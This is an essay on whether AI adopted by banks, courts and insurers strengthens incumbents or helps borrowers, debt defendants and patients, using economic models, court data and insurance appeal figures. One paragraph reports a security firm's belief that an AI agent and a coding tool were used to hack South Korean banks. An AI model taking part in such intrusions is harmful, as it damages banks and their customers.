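# When Banks, Courts and Insurers Adopt AI: Does It Entrench Existing Power or Check It?

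## What it means for banks, courts and insurers to absorb AI

Banks, courts and insurers make decisions that most people cannot avoid for long. Banks decide who may borrow and at what price, courts decide who wins disputes, and insurers decide which losses to pay for. Banks have used statistical scoring in lending for decades, and all three institutions are now trying newer kinds of AI. Place (2026), in *Tech leaders say AI could end humanity. Banks still love it*, reported in September that banks were as enthusiastic as ever about using AI to cut costs, even after a month of dire public warnings about it. People disagree about how this affects power. AI might make these institutions harder to challenge or compete with, or it might help the people and firms affected by their decisions.

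### One person, three decisions

Suppose that in one year, a bank turns down a Los Angeles woman's loan application, a company she has never heard of sues her over an old credit card balance, and her health insurer refuses to pay for a scan.

The bank's decision rests largely on a prediction of whether she will repay. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), by the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab and a group of large banks, describes a simple policy in which a lender using the usual 300 to 850 credit score scale approves anyone who scores 700 or more, rejects anyone under 600 and reviews the rest more closely. The score also affects the terms. In the framework's illustration, a borrower with a score of 760 pays 6% interest on a mortgage and a borrower with 660 pays 6.7%.

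US law entitles a rejected loan applicant to the "principal reasons" for the refusal, but not to the loan. She can correct a mistake in her credit report and apply again, or try another lender. Her outside option, meaning what she would get if this negotiation failed, depends on whether other lenders see anything different in her record, and often they will be looking at the same credit file. If she has a thin file, meaning a credit record with too little history for an accurate score, the next lender may well refuse her or charge her more. FinRegLab reports that about a quarter of American adults have little or no traditional credit history.

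The company suing her is a debt buyer, a firm that buys unpaid debts from the original lenders and tries to collect them. The court has to decide whether she owes the money and whether the company has proved it. In many states a defendant must file a formal written answer by a tight deadline, sometimes after paying hundreds of dollars in fees, according to a consultant quoted by The Journalist's Resource. Most people do nothing. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, report that defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in the Los Angeles court. If the defendant doesn't respond, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a contest. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data* (2022) reports that up to 82% of debt suits end this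 way. After a default judgment, the court can take part of her wages, seize her property or empty her bank account. She cannot take her case to a competing court, so her alternative is whatever settlement the debt buyer will accept.

She would probably be a self-represented litigant, a person who goes to court without a lawyer (American courts say "pro se"). Stanford University (2026) estimates that state courts receive some 20 million civil cases a year and that at least one side has no lawyer in about three-quarters of them. In debt cases, less than 4% of defendants have a lawyer, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). Her opponent is a repeat player, a party that is often in the same kind of dispute. One company, LVNV Funding, filed 23% of the debt suits brought in 2025 in the four states with data. A repeat player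 can spread the work of learning the rules over thousands of cases, while she has to learn them for one.

A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a scan can file an internal appeal, asking the insurer to reconsider. If it still refuses, she may have the right to an independent external review. She can also switch insurers at the next enrolment period, but that will not pay for this scan. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or 19% of the total. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of those denials, and insurers upheld 66% of the ones they appealed.

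Each of these routes is a check, a way for someone outside an institution to contest, reverse or escape its decision. A check can exist in law and still have little effect. Part of the problem is that many patients don't know about it. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to an outside review. About a third of insurance appeals succeed, which suggests that appealing is worthwhile for at least some people, though those who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't.

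### Three uses of AI

Three uses of AI bear on her situation, and they work quite differently.

A scoring model uses records of past cases to predict an outcome, such as a loan default or the size of an insurance loss. Traditional credit models mostly use logistic regression, a formula that gives each input (such as missed payments or the share of a credit limit in use) a fairly stable weight. Machine learning models search for combinations of inputs automatically. For example, FinRegLab notes that a recent missed payment may indicate much less risk on a card the customer rarely uses than on one she uses all the time. Someone building a traditional model by hand might make separate formulas for fewer than a dozen groups of applicants, while a learning algorithm can explore hundreds of variations. Banks train a machine learning model on a fixed set of data and leave it unchanged until they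 choose to update it, which makes it easier to test. They do not widely use generative AI, which writes text, to decide on loans, because they doubt they can manage the risks.

Upstart, an online lender, is a current example. In *Building the Road*, its chief risk officer, Annie Delgado, writes that its AI approves 43% more applicants than traditional models based on the FICO credit score, at interest rates 33% lower, and that the company fully automates 91% of its loans. Upstart chose the baseline for the first two figures, and a different one could give a smaller gap.

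Language models draft and review documents. In Los Angeles, court staff receive as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, and they spend about four minutes on each, though the average file is about 55 pages long. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have ended in a smaller judgment, and 32% had errors the plaintiff should have had to fix first. They built a "Default Assistant" to help with these reviews. For each legal requirement, the software finds the relevant pages and a language model picks out quotations. The software checks that each quotation appears in the file, and the model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" with the quotations attached. Staff and judges make the final decision.

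In a trial with 66 law students, those with an AI assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement than those without it. The students had up to ten minutes a case and an explicit checklist, so court staff might see larger or smaller gains. Even the unaided students rejected more bad cases than the court had. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough to bar judgment, but the court rejected none on the grounds the audit covered.

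Agents are AI systems that take actions towards a goal, such as sending messages, filling in forms or running code, with little step-by-step direction. A personal AI agent searches, negotiates, files or appeals for an individual. The woman in Los Angeles might want one to compare lenders, answer the lawsuit and appeal the denial. KFF expects that AI tools may help people appeal denied claims. Criminals may also be using agents. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike believes a person in China used a Chinese-developed agent, along with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, to hack South Korean banks. It also reports that American regulators are asking banks whether they can control their own increasingly autonomous systems.

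### Absorption and access

An incumbent is an organisation that already holds the customers, licence, data or legal authority in its field. It absorbs AI when it brings the technology into its own procedures while keeping its position and its control over decisions. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) describes an example at the Los Angeles court, which pays about $314,000 for a pilot of Learned Hand, a tool that does research, summarises motions and helps draft tentative rulings. Six judges and their research attorneys use it, mainly on civil cases. Court leaders keep authority over the tool. They decide whether to extend it to criminal or family cases, and they evaluate it every quarter by criteria they would not describe in detail. The court would not say whether litigants know about the testing. A spokesperson said that staff test the tool only on motions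 that judges have already decided, though the contract permits tests on live cases.

Outsiders can gain access to an institution's data, customers or procedures by negotiation or by right. Negotiated access is on terms that the institution agrees to and can change, while the law guarantees access by right whether or not the institution consents. The Default Assistant project involved both. The researchers could read debt case files in Los Angeles by right because the files are public records, but they needed the court's cooperation to give its staff a tool, and the court can withdraw that cooperation.

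Upstart has relied mostly on negotiated access to other institutions. It has a model but lacks some of the complementary assets, such as customers, licences and data, that a firm needs to earn money from an invention. Delgado counts more than 100 partners that originate loans and 248 state licences, and she puts the cost of capital and regulatory infrastructure at roughly $135 a loan. Even a small change to the product can require coordination with many partners. In March 2026 Upstart applied for a national bank charter, and in July the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, granted preliminary conditional approval in *Corporate Decision #1382* (2026). If the bank opens, Upstart will need other institutions' permission for fewer of its activities.

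Entrenchment is a lasting rise in an incumbent's advantage, either over its rivals or over the people subject to its decisions. A bank that adopts a better model a year before its competitors has a lead, but the lead won't last if they can copy the model.

### Two questions and two relations of power

AI in these institutions can leave people better off and also increase the institution's advantage over them. Arguments about it often fail to separate the two effects.

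In an invented example, a woman wants to borrow $10,000 for a year. Her bank offers her 15% and the next best lender offers 16%, so switching would cost her $100. The bank then trains a model on her account history, learns that she is a safer borrower than her credit score suggests, and offers 12%. Other lenders cannot see her account and still offer 16%. She saves $300, but switching would now cost her $400, so the bank has much more room to raise its price or attach conditions before she would leave. If she had a right to take her account history to a rival, and the rival then offered 12.5%, she would keep the saving and switching would cost only $50.

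Something similar happened in the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute that draws on the historian William Cronon, standard grades let traders buy grain without inspecting it, which made a national market possible. But because the grades were crude, the owners of grain elevators could blend just enough good grain into poorer grain for the mixture to earn a higher grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold it to them. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble organising against a system that looked merely technical.

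The word "power" also covers two relations, one between an incumbent and rival firms, such as an established bank and Upstart, and the other between an institution and the individuals it decides about. The same development can affect the two differently. A national charter would make Upstart a stronger competitor to the banks it now depends on, but an applicant whom Upstart's model rejects would be in much the same position as one whom an old bank rejects, with a list of reasons and the option of trying elsewhere. FinRegLab expects that models combining credit records with bank account data could widen access to credit and also give early adopters a significant competitive advantage, so borrowers might have more options while smaller lenders fall behind.

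Courts do not fit this scheme well. They have few real rivals, so their relation with the individual matters most, but a debt case also involves a third party, such as a debt buyer. A tool that catches a debt buyer's missing paperwork helps the defendant against the buyer but does not change the court's authority over the defendant.

### Three views

On the first view, absorbing AI strengthens those already in charge, because they hold the customers, licences, data and legal authority that make AI useful and can set the terms on which others take part. On the second view, AI helps the people these institutions deal with, because it makes expert help cheap enough for a borrower, defendant or patient to contest a decision or find a better offer. On the third view, slow adoption by many separate institutions keeps power dispersed, which guards against extreme power concentration, where a very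 small group holds vast power that nobody else can check.

The first and third views can both be true. A thousand banks could each gain more power over their own customers without any one bank or outside company coming to dominate the industry.

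## The view that absorption strengthens those already in charge

People who hold this view tend to argue from the record of earlier technologies. *Artificial Power* (AI Now Institute, 2025) says that automated decision systems, in banking and other fields, have for more than a decade concentrated power among "the deployers of the tech" and left the people subject to their decisions less able to contest them. The institute opposes the large technology companies' plans for AI. Its claim covers nearly every use of the technology, which makes it too broad to help much with any particular institution. The better reasons for believing this view about banks, courts and insurers come from economics, law and sociology, and most are decades old.

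### Owning what an invention needs

In the late 1960s Godfrey Hounsfield, a research engineer at the British company EMI, did the work that led to the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. EMI began selling it in the United States in 1973. Within six years the company had lost its market lead, and within eight it had left the business. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979, the same year that collapsing scanner sales forced EMI to accept a rescue by another firm.

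Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 article, attributes much of EMI's failure in the scanner market to its lack of complementary assets. Hospitals needed training, support and servicing for such a sophisticated machine, which EMI could not provide but its competitors General Electric and Technicare already could. They could also take a scanner apart and copy its essential features.

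Teece thinks that who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can copy it and what kind of assets it needs. Patents often fail to stop copying, because competitors can invent around them at modest cost. A maker of running shoes can use generic factory equipment for everything except the moulds for the soles, but other inventions need specialised assets that are risky to build. An inventor who needs specialised assets and whose idea is easy to copy is in a weak position. Teece writes that in the rare case where incumbents have an airtight monopoly over those assets, they could conceivably take all of the profits.

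Lending fits this view fairly well. A start-up like Upstart can rent computers from many suppliers, but it can't easily buy ten years of a bank's account history.

An inventor in this position may prefer to sell. Gans, Hsu and Stern (2002), in *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?*, studied when start-ups profit by competing with established firms and when they cooperate with them through licences, alliances or acquisitions. They expected cooperation to pay better where the start-up had secure intellectual property, where deals were cheap to arrange and where entering the market meant heavy, unrecoverable costs. Their data covered 118 projects in five high-technology sectors, including biotechnology and software. Start-ups that had no patent and could get the other assets they needed cooperated less than 15% of the time, while those that had a patent and could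 not easily get those assets cooperated more than 55% of the time. The measure of access to assets is rough, because the researchers asked managers how important it was to control things like distribution and took a low rating as a sign that the assets were too expensive to acquire.

Patents can help incumbents, though people usually think of a patent as a small firm's protection against big ones. A start-up has to reveal its idea to sell it, and without a patent the buyer might take it. A patent makes the sale safer, so the start-up gets paid and the incumbent keeps its market. Something like this seems to have happened in pharmaceuticals. Start-ups made the initial discoveries behind most biotechnology drugs, yet seven of the ten largest independent drug companies in 1997 had already been among the top fifteen in 1973.

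Gans (2014), in *Negotiating for the Market*, gives another reason for cooperation, which he had worked out earlier with Scott Stern. A monopolist earns more than two competitors combined, so a start-up and an incumbent can both gain by agreeing not to compete. Their customers then miss any price cut that competition would have brought.

### A bargain between a start-up and a bank

Suppose a start-up and a bank could earn $100 million a year together by using the start-up's credit model on the bank's customers. Without a deal, the start-up could earn $10 million by lending on its own, and the bank could earn $40 million with its existing methods. The deal therefore creates an extra $50 million. If they split that equally, each gets $25 million more than it would have earned alone, so the start-up ends up with $35 million and the bank with $65 million.

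The bank gets more because it could earn more without a deal, even if the start-up did all the inventing. If the two could earn V together, and the start-up could earn s alone and the bank b, the start-up receives (V + s − b) / 2. Each extra unit the start-up could earn alone therefore adds half a unit to what it receives.

Now suppose a law lets customers send their account data to the start-up, which raises its outside option from 10 to 40. The two would now earn 80 apart, so a deal adds only 20 and each side gets 50. The law has moved 15 from the bank to the start-up, although the joint value is still 100 and they may sign the same contract at a different price. A researcher who measured the law's effect by counting how many start-ups left their partner banks would miss this shift.

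In this example, the deal leaves the bank's lead over the start-up unchanged at 30 (40 against 10 before, 65 against 35 after). Entrenchment requires that lead to grow, which could happen if the bank learns from the partnership. If the bank's staff come to understand the model well enough to earn 60 without the start-up, the bank will get 75 when the contract is renewed and the start-up only 25. Teece warns that a partner may imitate the inventor's technology and then compete with the inventor. Gans adds that a start-up that licenses its invention gains less experience of producing and selling it, while the incumbent gains more.

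The example assumes that both sides know all the numbers, that there is only one bank and one start-up, and that they split the gain equally. If several banks wanted the model, the start-up could get a better deal by having them compete. A start-up that was running out of cash would probably settle for less than an equal split. The example also keeps the bank's outside option at 40, although a start-up able to earn 40 alone would probably take some business from the bank. If that lowered the bank's outside option to 30, the start-up would get 55. The example leaves out borrowers, who could pay more or less under any of these splits.

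### The party that will be back in court

The law professor Marc Galanter came to a similar conclusion about litigation in his 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, which starts from the parties to a case instead of the rules. Insurance companies, prosecutors and finance companies are repeat players, while a divorcing spouse or a person hurt in a car crash is usually what Galanter calls a "one-shotter".

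The repeat player gains some of its advantages before any dispute, since it usually writes the contract and decides what records to keep. It gains others through familiarity. Galanter quotes a study of a small claims court in which the clerk scheduled cases so that one or two of the largest creditors appeared each day. This evened out the clerk's workload and saved the creditors from coming in every day. Over several months the clerk and the creditors got to know each other, and the clerk became more receptive to the creditors' side than to the debtors'. The observer saw no other sign of favouritism.

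A repeat player can also afford to risk losing individual cases. An insurer that defends thousands of claims hardly cares about losing one, while an injured person who might get nothing at trial has good reason to take a low offer.

Repeat players can also influence the rules themselves. Courts make some of their rules by deciding cases, and a repeat player can choose which of its cases they decide by settling the others. A debt buyer with a thousand similar claims might sensibly forgive one $2,000 debt rather than risk a ruling that would undermine the rest. The defendant would also have good reason to accept, because she doesn't expect to be sued again. Galanter therefore expects precedents to favour repeat players on the whole, even if every judge is fair.

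Galanter allows for exceptions. Someone the police repeatedly arrest for drunkenness is a repeat player with hardly any of these advantages, because he lacks the resources to plan ahead. A one-shotter who doesn't have to deal with the other side again can sometimes bargain harder, if she can do real damage and seems willing to. He also calls the essay speculative and tentative.

Engstrom and Engstrom (2023), in *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, expect software to widen the repeat player's lead, at least in the near to medium term, because some of the most powerful tools need data on confidential settlements and only repeat players have much of it.

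Their best evidence is Colossus, a program that insurers have used since the 1990s to value injury claims from car accidents. Before Colossus, a claims adjuster would add up the victim's medical bills and similar costs, multiply by two or three, and adjust the figure based on experience. With Colossus, the adjuster enters details of the injury and treatment, along with the name of the claimant's lawyer, and the program produces a recommended settlement range. At some insurers, adjusters need a supervisor's permission to go outside the range. The consulting firm McKinsey, which helped Allstate introduce the system, reported reductions of around 20% on the claims Colossus evaluated.

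It is hard to say how much of that 20% was unfair. Engstrom and Engstrom think Colossus probably reduced payments on fraudulent claims and made offers more consistent. But a former Allstate manager testified that the company told her to leave out jury awards and any settlement above $50,000 when she helped set up the Kentucky database. In a 2010 settlement with regulators, Allstate agreed to pay $10 million and change how it used the program, but New York's regulator said the investigation had found no systemic underpayment.

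Claimants' lawyers didn't refuse the low offers together, though in principle they could have. The median jury award in a car accident case was about $17,000 in 2005, which would bring the lawyer around $5,500, too little to justify many trials. McKinsey had noticed this and advised Allstate to "win by exploiting the economics of the practice of law."

Walmart, working with a law firm and the technology company LegalMation, has tools that reportedly draft legal papers and predict a case's outcome and cost, partly from the identity of the plaintiff's lawyer. A company with good predictions can settle the strong claims and fight the weak ones, a result Engstrom and Engstrom call the "litigation of losers". This extends Galanter's argument about precedent to companies that can predict cases more accurately. The practice could also affect damages, since judges in many states decide whether an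 award is reasonable by looking at past awards, which would increasingly come from weak cases.

They show that the tools exist and give a plausible account of where the tools lead, but they don't measure any shift in precedent. They report that plaintiffs won 70% of federal civil cases litigated to judgment in 1985 and have won 40% or fewer in recent decades. They note that this drop has many possible causes, including a change in the kinds of case people bring.

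They are less gloomy about software that searches documents for evidence. The software makes each document cheaper to find, so a judge could let plaintiffs ask for more. If the judge keeps requests at their old size, the savings go to the side that has to produce the documents, usually the large defendant.

The chapter came out in February 2023, before chatbots were in wide use as legal advisers. Chatbots weaken the part of Galanter's argument that rests on expertise, but they do little to give claimants the settlement data that insurers hold. A claimant can now get a decent explanation of how whiplash claims work, but she can't learn from a chatbot what her insurer paid the last 10,000 people with whiplash.

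### Taking in the challenger

An institution can also deal with a challenger by giving it a place inside. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick called this co-optation, which he defined as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to its stability or existence.

His case was the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region. To win local acceptance, the agency ran its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges and their advisers, who had close ties to better-off farmers. Those interests then gained influence inside the agency. It retreated from its policy of keeping the land around its reservoirs publicly owned, and its agricultural staff sided against another federal agency that served poorer farmers.

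In Selznick's case, the TVA was the newcomer, and the established interests it took in changed it. They used their position in ways that still favoured people who were already doing well in the valley. This differs from the way people often use "co-optation", to mean that a powerful institution absorbs its critics. Selznick also distinguished between sharing real power and sharing only its appearance or the administrative work that goes with it.

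That distinction is useful for AI. In the Los Angeles court's trial of Learned Hand, the vendor has a place in the court's work but little power over it. A legal aid group invited by a court to join a committee overseeing such a tool would have real power if it could stop a bad launch. If it could only comment, the court would gain a defence against criticism, and the group might become reluctant to attack a project with its name on it. Selznick's book is one detailed case study, so it shows how co-optation works but not how often it happens.

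### Computers in city hall

There is some systematic evidence about who gained from an earlier wave of computing. From 1973 to 1978, researchers at the University of California, Irvine studied how American local governments used computers. *Computers and Politics* (Danziger et al., 1982), the book that came out of the project, argues for "reinforcement politics", the idea that computers serve whoever is already dominant.

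Kraemer and Dutton, who later co-wrote the book, tested reinforcement politics against four other predictions in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform* (1979). Computers might shift power to professional managers, to technical experts or to elected politicians, or they might benefit all of these groups. Under reinforcement politics, the winners would differ from city to city depending on who was already in control.

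In 1976 the researchers collected data in 42 cities with more than 50,000 people, chosen to include different levels and arrangements of computing. They sent questionnaires to managers, mayors, council members and planners. Investigators also spent an average of three person-weeks in each city and rated what they saw on a standard form. They concluded that computing tended to follow and reinforce the existing pattern of power, whether one group dominated the city or several shared control.

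The shifts were probably smaller than many writers of the time had predicted, because officials didn't use the computers much. Any given type of official generally used the data banks on the city's population and economy in only about 10% of cities, and used them only in exceptional cases in about half. The study has important limits. The researchers observed each city only once, but shifts in power happen over years. They also looked at power among officials, and could only suggest how computers affected the relationship between city hall and residents.

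Kraemer and Kling (1985), in *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations*, come closer to that relation. They surveyed more than 700 cities and counties, of which about 80% responded, and listed 264 computer applications that local governments could adopt. They sorted the applications by whether they served the public directly or supported administration, and by how much control they gave the government over people. Applications that served the public directly with little control over anyone made up 19% of the list but only about 12% of what governments had adopted, and governments favoured finance and policing.

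A city could have ended up with this mix without anyone protecting their power, by buying whatever paid for itself first. Kraemer and Kling point out that traditional activities such as accounting were the easiest to computerise and saved money quickly. Even so, the finance office got better tools that the library mostly lacked.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that computers had arrived just in time to save American institutions that were struggling with growing volumes of work. Without computers, those institutions might have had to change. He suggested, for instance, that if computers had not propped up the welfare system, somebody might have thought of replacing much of it with a negative income tax, which pays money to people whose earnings fall below a threshold.

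I doubt anyone can test this for the country as a whole, since an overloaded welfare office might just as easily have served people worse. The argument is easier to apply to a single institution. The Los Angeles court could respond to its flood of requests for default judgments by pressing for a different way of handling debt cases, or it could buy software that lets its staff get through the files. The software might well spare some defendants from wrongful judgments, but it would also make the current system more bearable for the court and so reduce the pressure to replace it.

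### When incumbents lose

The main difficulty for this view is that incumbents sometimes lose. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, explained why by studying technologies that start out worse on the measures established customers care about, but then improve. In the 1980s, 5.25-inch disk drives held less data than 8-inch drives, were slower, and cost more per megabyte. Minicomputer makers rejected them, so the leading drive companies had little reason to pursue them. The smaller drives improved and came to dominate the market.

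Marx, Gans and Hsu (2014), in *Dynamic Commercialization Strategies for Disruptive Technologies*, question whether disruption has to end with the incumbent's defeat. They followed 579 speech recognition firms from 1952 to 2010. About 60% began by competing and 38% by cooperating with other companies. Firms with disruptive technology, such as recognition software that needed no special hardware, were more likely to compete first and cooperate later. Vlingo, for example, released its own smartphone app to prove that its technology worked, then licensed the technology to phone makers. A challenger that seems to threaten incumbents may therefore end up licensing its technology to them.

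The study covers one industry, with strong patents, and excludes publicly traded firms. Gans lists Apple, Google and Facebook among the well-known companies that turned down the chance to sell and came to lead their markets. His explanation is that selling can deprive a start-up of the experience it would need to win the next round of competition.

Competition among incumbents also affects whether start-ups cooperate with them. *Market Entry by High Technology Startups* reports that more innovative start-ups are less likely to cooperate with incumbents in highly competitive American markets, but more likely to do so in less competitive ones.

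The view that absorption favours incumbents depends on several conditions. Newcomers must need something that only incumbents have and that the law does not give them. Incumbents must be able to copy the technology or buy it on good terms, which may not be possible with AI models that only a few companies can build. The view is also more likely to hold if AI improves what incumbents already do for the customers they already want.

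For banks, the last condition looks the weakest. Many banks have not tried hard to win borrowers with little credit history, and a lender that served these borrowers badly at first and then improved would fit Christensen's pattern. The bank's licence and account data would still slow that lender down, but how much depends heavily on whether the lender has a legal right to the data.

Courts have no such challengers. The advantage that matters most to the woman facing a debt suit in Los Angeles is the debt buyer's, and it will shrink only if she gets better help or information, or if the court checks the debt buyer's claims more carefully.

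## The view that AI gives weaker parties a counterweight

The woman facing a debt suit in Los Angeles could in principle hire a lawyer, make the debt buyer prove it owns her debt, and look for other people the same company has sued on weak evidence. She does none of this because it would cost more than she could hope to save. On the second view, AI could make this work cheap enough to be worth doing.

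### Why organised interests tend to win

Seb Krier makes the most ambitious version of the argument in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluting factory and its neighbour could settle their conflict without regulation. If the factory gained more from polluting than the neighbour lost, it could pay her enough to leave both better off. In practice, people have to find each other, agree on terms and make sure everyone keeps to them. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs.

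Organising is much harder for some people than for others. Suppose a factory would gain $1 million by raising its emissions, and 10,000 residents would each lose $200. The residents would lose $2 million in all, but joining a campaign would take each of them time worth more than $200, so nobody starts one. The factory can act alone. Krier thinks this is why a polluter is more likely to get its way in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, even where the harm in the favela is greater. Small groups of ordinary people can also benefit from this imbalance. A few motivated homeowners can block a new building, while the people who would have had cheaper rents don't know they have lost out.

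Krier imagines that each person will have an agent that acts for her based on her preferences. The agents of 10,000 residents could find each other almost instantly and name a joint price for accepting pollution. The agent of a family whose child has asthma could request a fee from diesel trucks that use the family's street, and each truck's agent would pay or choose another route.

One member of a coalition can hold out for an absurd price. Krier suggests a bargaining club in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest sum she would accept, and software turns the numbers into a single offer that the developer can take or leave. Everyone gets the same price, so he reasons that overstating your minimum can only kill the deal. This seems right for most members, but if everyone has to agree, the homeowner with the highest minimum sets the price and gains by exaggerating a little. Krier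 would also make people who name very high prices pay a regular percentage of them, which would make exaggeration expensive.

Something similar could work against an insurer. If patients were refused the same scan, their agents could pool files, arguments and results, which would give the patients some of the knowledge of past cases that makes a repeat player strong. Krier's own insurance example is more cooperative. An insurer offers a customer a lower premium if she lets her agent discourage her from buying sugary food. A reader commenting on the essay at the Cosmos Institute, its publisher, asked people to picture the other side of the deal, in which the insurer gets her diet and exercise data.

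Krier would still rely on the state to enforce the deals in court and to decide in law who starts with which rights. Those starting rights affect who ends up richer. If a factory needs the residents' permission to pollute, it has to pay them, but if it has a right to pollute, it can demand payment to stop. A bank customer's right to take her account history to a rival matters for the same reason.

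The idea has some official backing in Britain. In a programme thesis for the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Obadia (2026) writes that AI is collapsing these costs and describes agents that could find partners, negotiate and check compliance for people.

### Krier's answers on inequality

Rich people and large companies could buy better agents than everyone else. Krier expects this to matter less over time because agents will keep getting cheaper to run. He writes that work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might later cost pennies, and he compares agents to phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's.

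Krier suggests that governments or charities pay for a basic agent for people who can't afford even a cheap one, much as governments pay for public defenders. One way to do this would be "agent vouchers", modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, which people could spend with a provider of their choice. He would reserve generous support for things like healthcare decisions and legal representation and leave out parking disputes. But someone would have to decide which uses are essential, and he distrusts such central planning. So he also proposes giving everyone a basic allocation of computing power to use as they like, and thinks a mix of the two approaches might work best.

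The comparison with phones fits disputes less well than some other tasks, because a better agent on the other side might make yours less effective, whereas a billionaire's phone doesn't make your phone work any worse.

### Who supplies the agent

In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) give a more cautious economic analysis. They expect AI agents to be most useful in markets where one side has much more experience than the other. Most people buy a home perhaps once a decade, while the professionals they deal with handle sales every day, and an agent that has learned from millions of transactions could give the buyer some of that experience. Agents can also read every review and keep negotiating for months. The economists think the case for agents is strongest where companies profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a mobile phone contract that doesn't suit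 how they use their phones.

Shahidi and colleagues divide AI agents into two kinds by who supplies them. A "bring-your-own" agent works for the user across many companies' websites. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes from the company the user is dealing with, as a bowling alley lends its customers shoes. A bank's own assistant would be easy to use and could see a customer's whole account, but it might never mention that another bank charges less. The customer's own agent would compare banks but might see less of her data, and her bank could slow it down. The researchers think some platforms might eventually refuse access to any agent but their own.

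The economist David Rothschild argues in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* that agents could make it nearly free for customers and businesses to communicate, but that platforms can keep the cost high by restricting which agents may communicate with each other. He still expects consumers to end up with their own agents. Until the law changes, such an agent can gain access to a bank or insurer only by negotiation, though *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that platforms should have no more say over a user's agent than over her choice of browser.

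AI agents can also make a process worse for everyone. Many employers now get several times as many job applications as they used to, because AI has made applying nearly effortless, and they find it harder to pick out the right person. They used to be able to judge how much applicants wanted the job partly by the effort they put into applying. Shahidi and colleagues expect online platforms to respond by charging people to post or requiring them to prove who they are. A court or insurer flooded with filings could do the same, which would replace the barrier AI had removed with a new one.

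Past predictions give some reason for caution. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making prices easy to compare. This mostly didn't happen, partly because sellers made their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that the overall effect of AI agents on welfare is an empirical question.

### An appeal worth $300

AI could help patients at first, then stop helping them once insurers use it too. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay a $600 claim. Appeals of this kind succeed half the time, so an appeal is worth $300 on average, but it takes $400 worth of the patient's time, so nobody appeals. An AI tool then cuts the cost to $50, which makes appealing worthwhile. The insurer responds by automating its defence, and the success rate falls to 5%. An appeal is now worth only $30, so patients stop appealing.

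| | Chance of success | Average value of an appeal | Cost of appealing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient appeals by hand | 50% | $300 | $400 | −$100 |
| Patient uses AI | 50% | $300 | $50 | +$250 |
| Insurer uses AI too | 5% | $30 | $50 | −$20 |

If the appeal costs $50, it is worth filing as long as its chance of success is above about 8%. The outcome therefore depends mostly on how, and how far, the insurer can lower that chance.

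A health insurer might use AI to check claims more carefully before refusing them. It would then pay the valid ones straight away, and most of the remaining denials would be justified, so a 5% success rate on appeal would be good news. Or it might refuse the same claims as before and use AI to write much better rebuttals, so that many patients with valid claims lose their appeals. The success rate would look the same in both cases, and only an independent check of the denied claims would show which had happened.

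Who decides the appeal also matters. If the insurer's own staff or software decides, the insurer can lower the success rate just by becoming stricter. An outside reviewer who checks the claim against the policy and the medical record should be harder to sway, because a well-written rebuttal doesn't change why the doctor ordered the scan.

If agents cut the cost of filing to $5, appealing would be worthwhile again even at a 5% success rate, with an average gain of $25. But 19 in 20 patients who appealed would still lose, and the insurer could push the cost back up, for instance by requiring a phone call that an agent isn't allowed to make. An appeal over $6,000 would still be worth $300 on average at a 5% success rate, so an automated defence would discourage people with small claims first.

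The insurer also has more reason to invest than any one patient. If it refuses 1,000 such claims and every patient appeals with a 50% chance of winning, it expects to pay out $300,000, so it could sensibly spend nearly that much on a defence that stopped the appeals. A single patient could sensibly spend at most $300. If all 1,000 pooled their appeals, they would have the same $300,000 at stake as the insurer, which is probably the best argument for Krier's coalitions in this setting.

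Even while appeals work, they do little to deter the insurer from refusing valid claims. When it loses one, it pays only the $600 it already owed, plus the cost of handling the appeal. Refusing a valid claim therefore still makes financial sense unless the insurer also faces a penalty or loses customers.

### Stronger agents on the other side

Gradual disempowerment is the worry that people will slowly lose influence over society as AI takes over the roles that made institutions depend on them. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit supposes that everyone has a loyal personal agent and asks what agents companies and governments will have. He sees no good reason to think that individuals will get agents and companies won't, and companies can spend far more on theirs.

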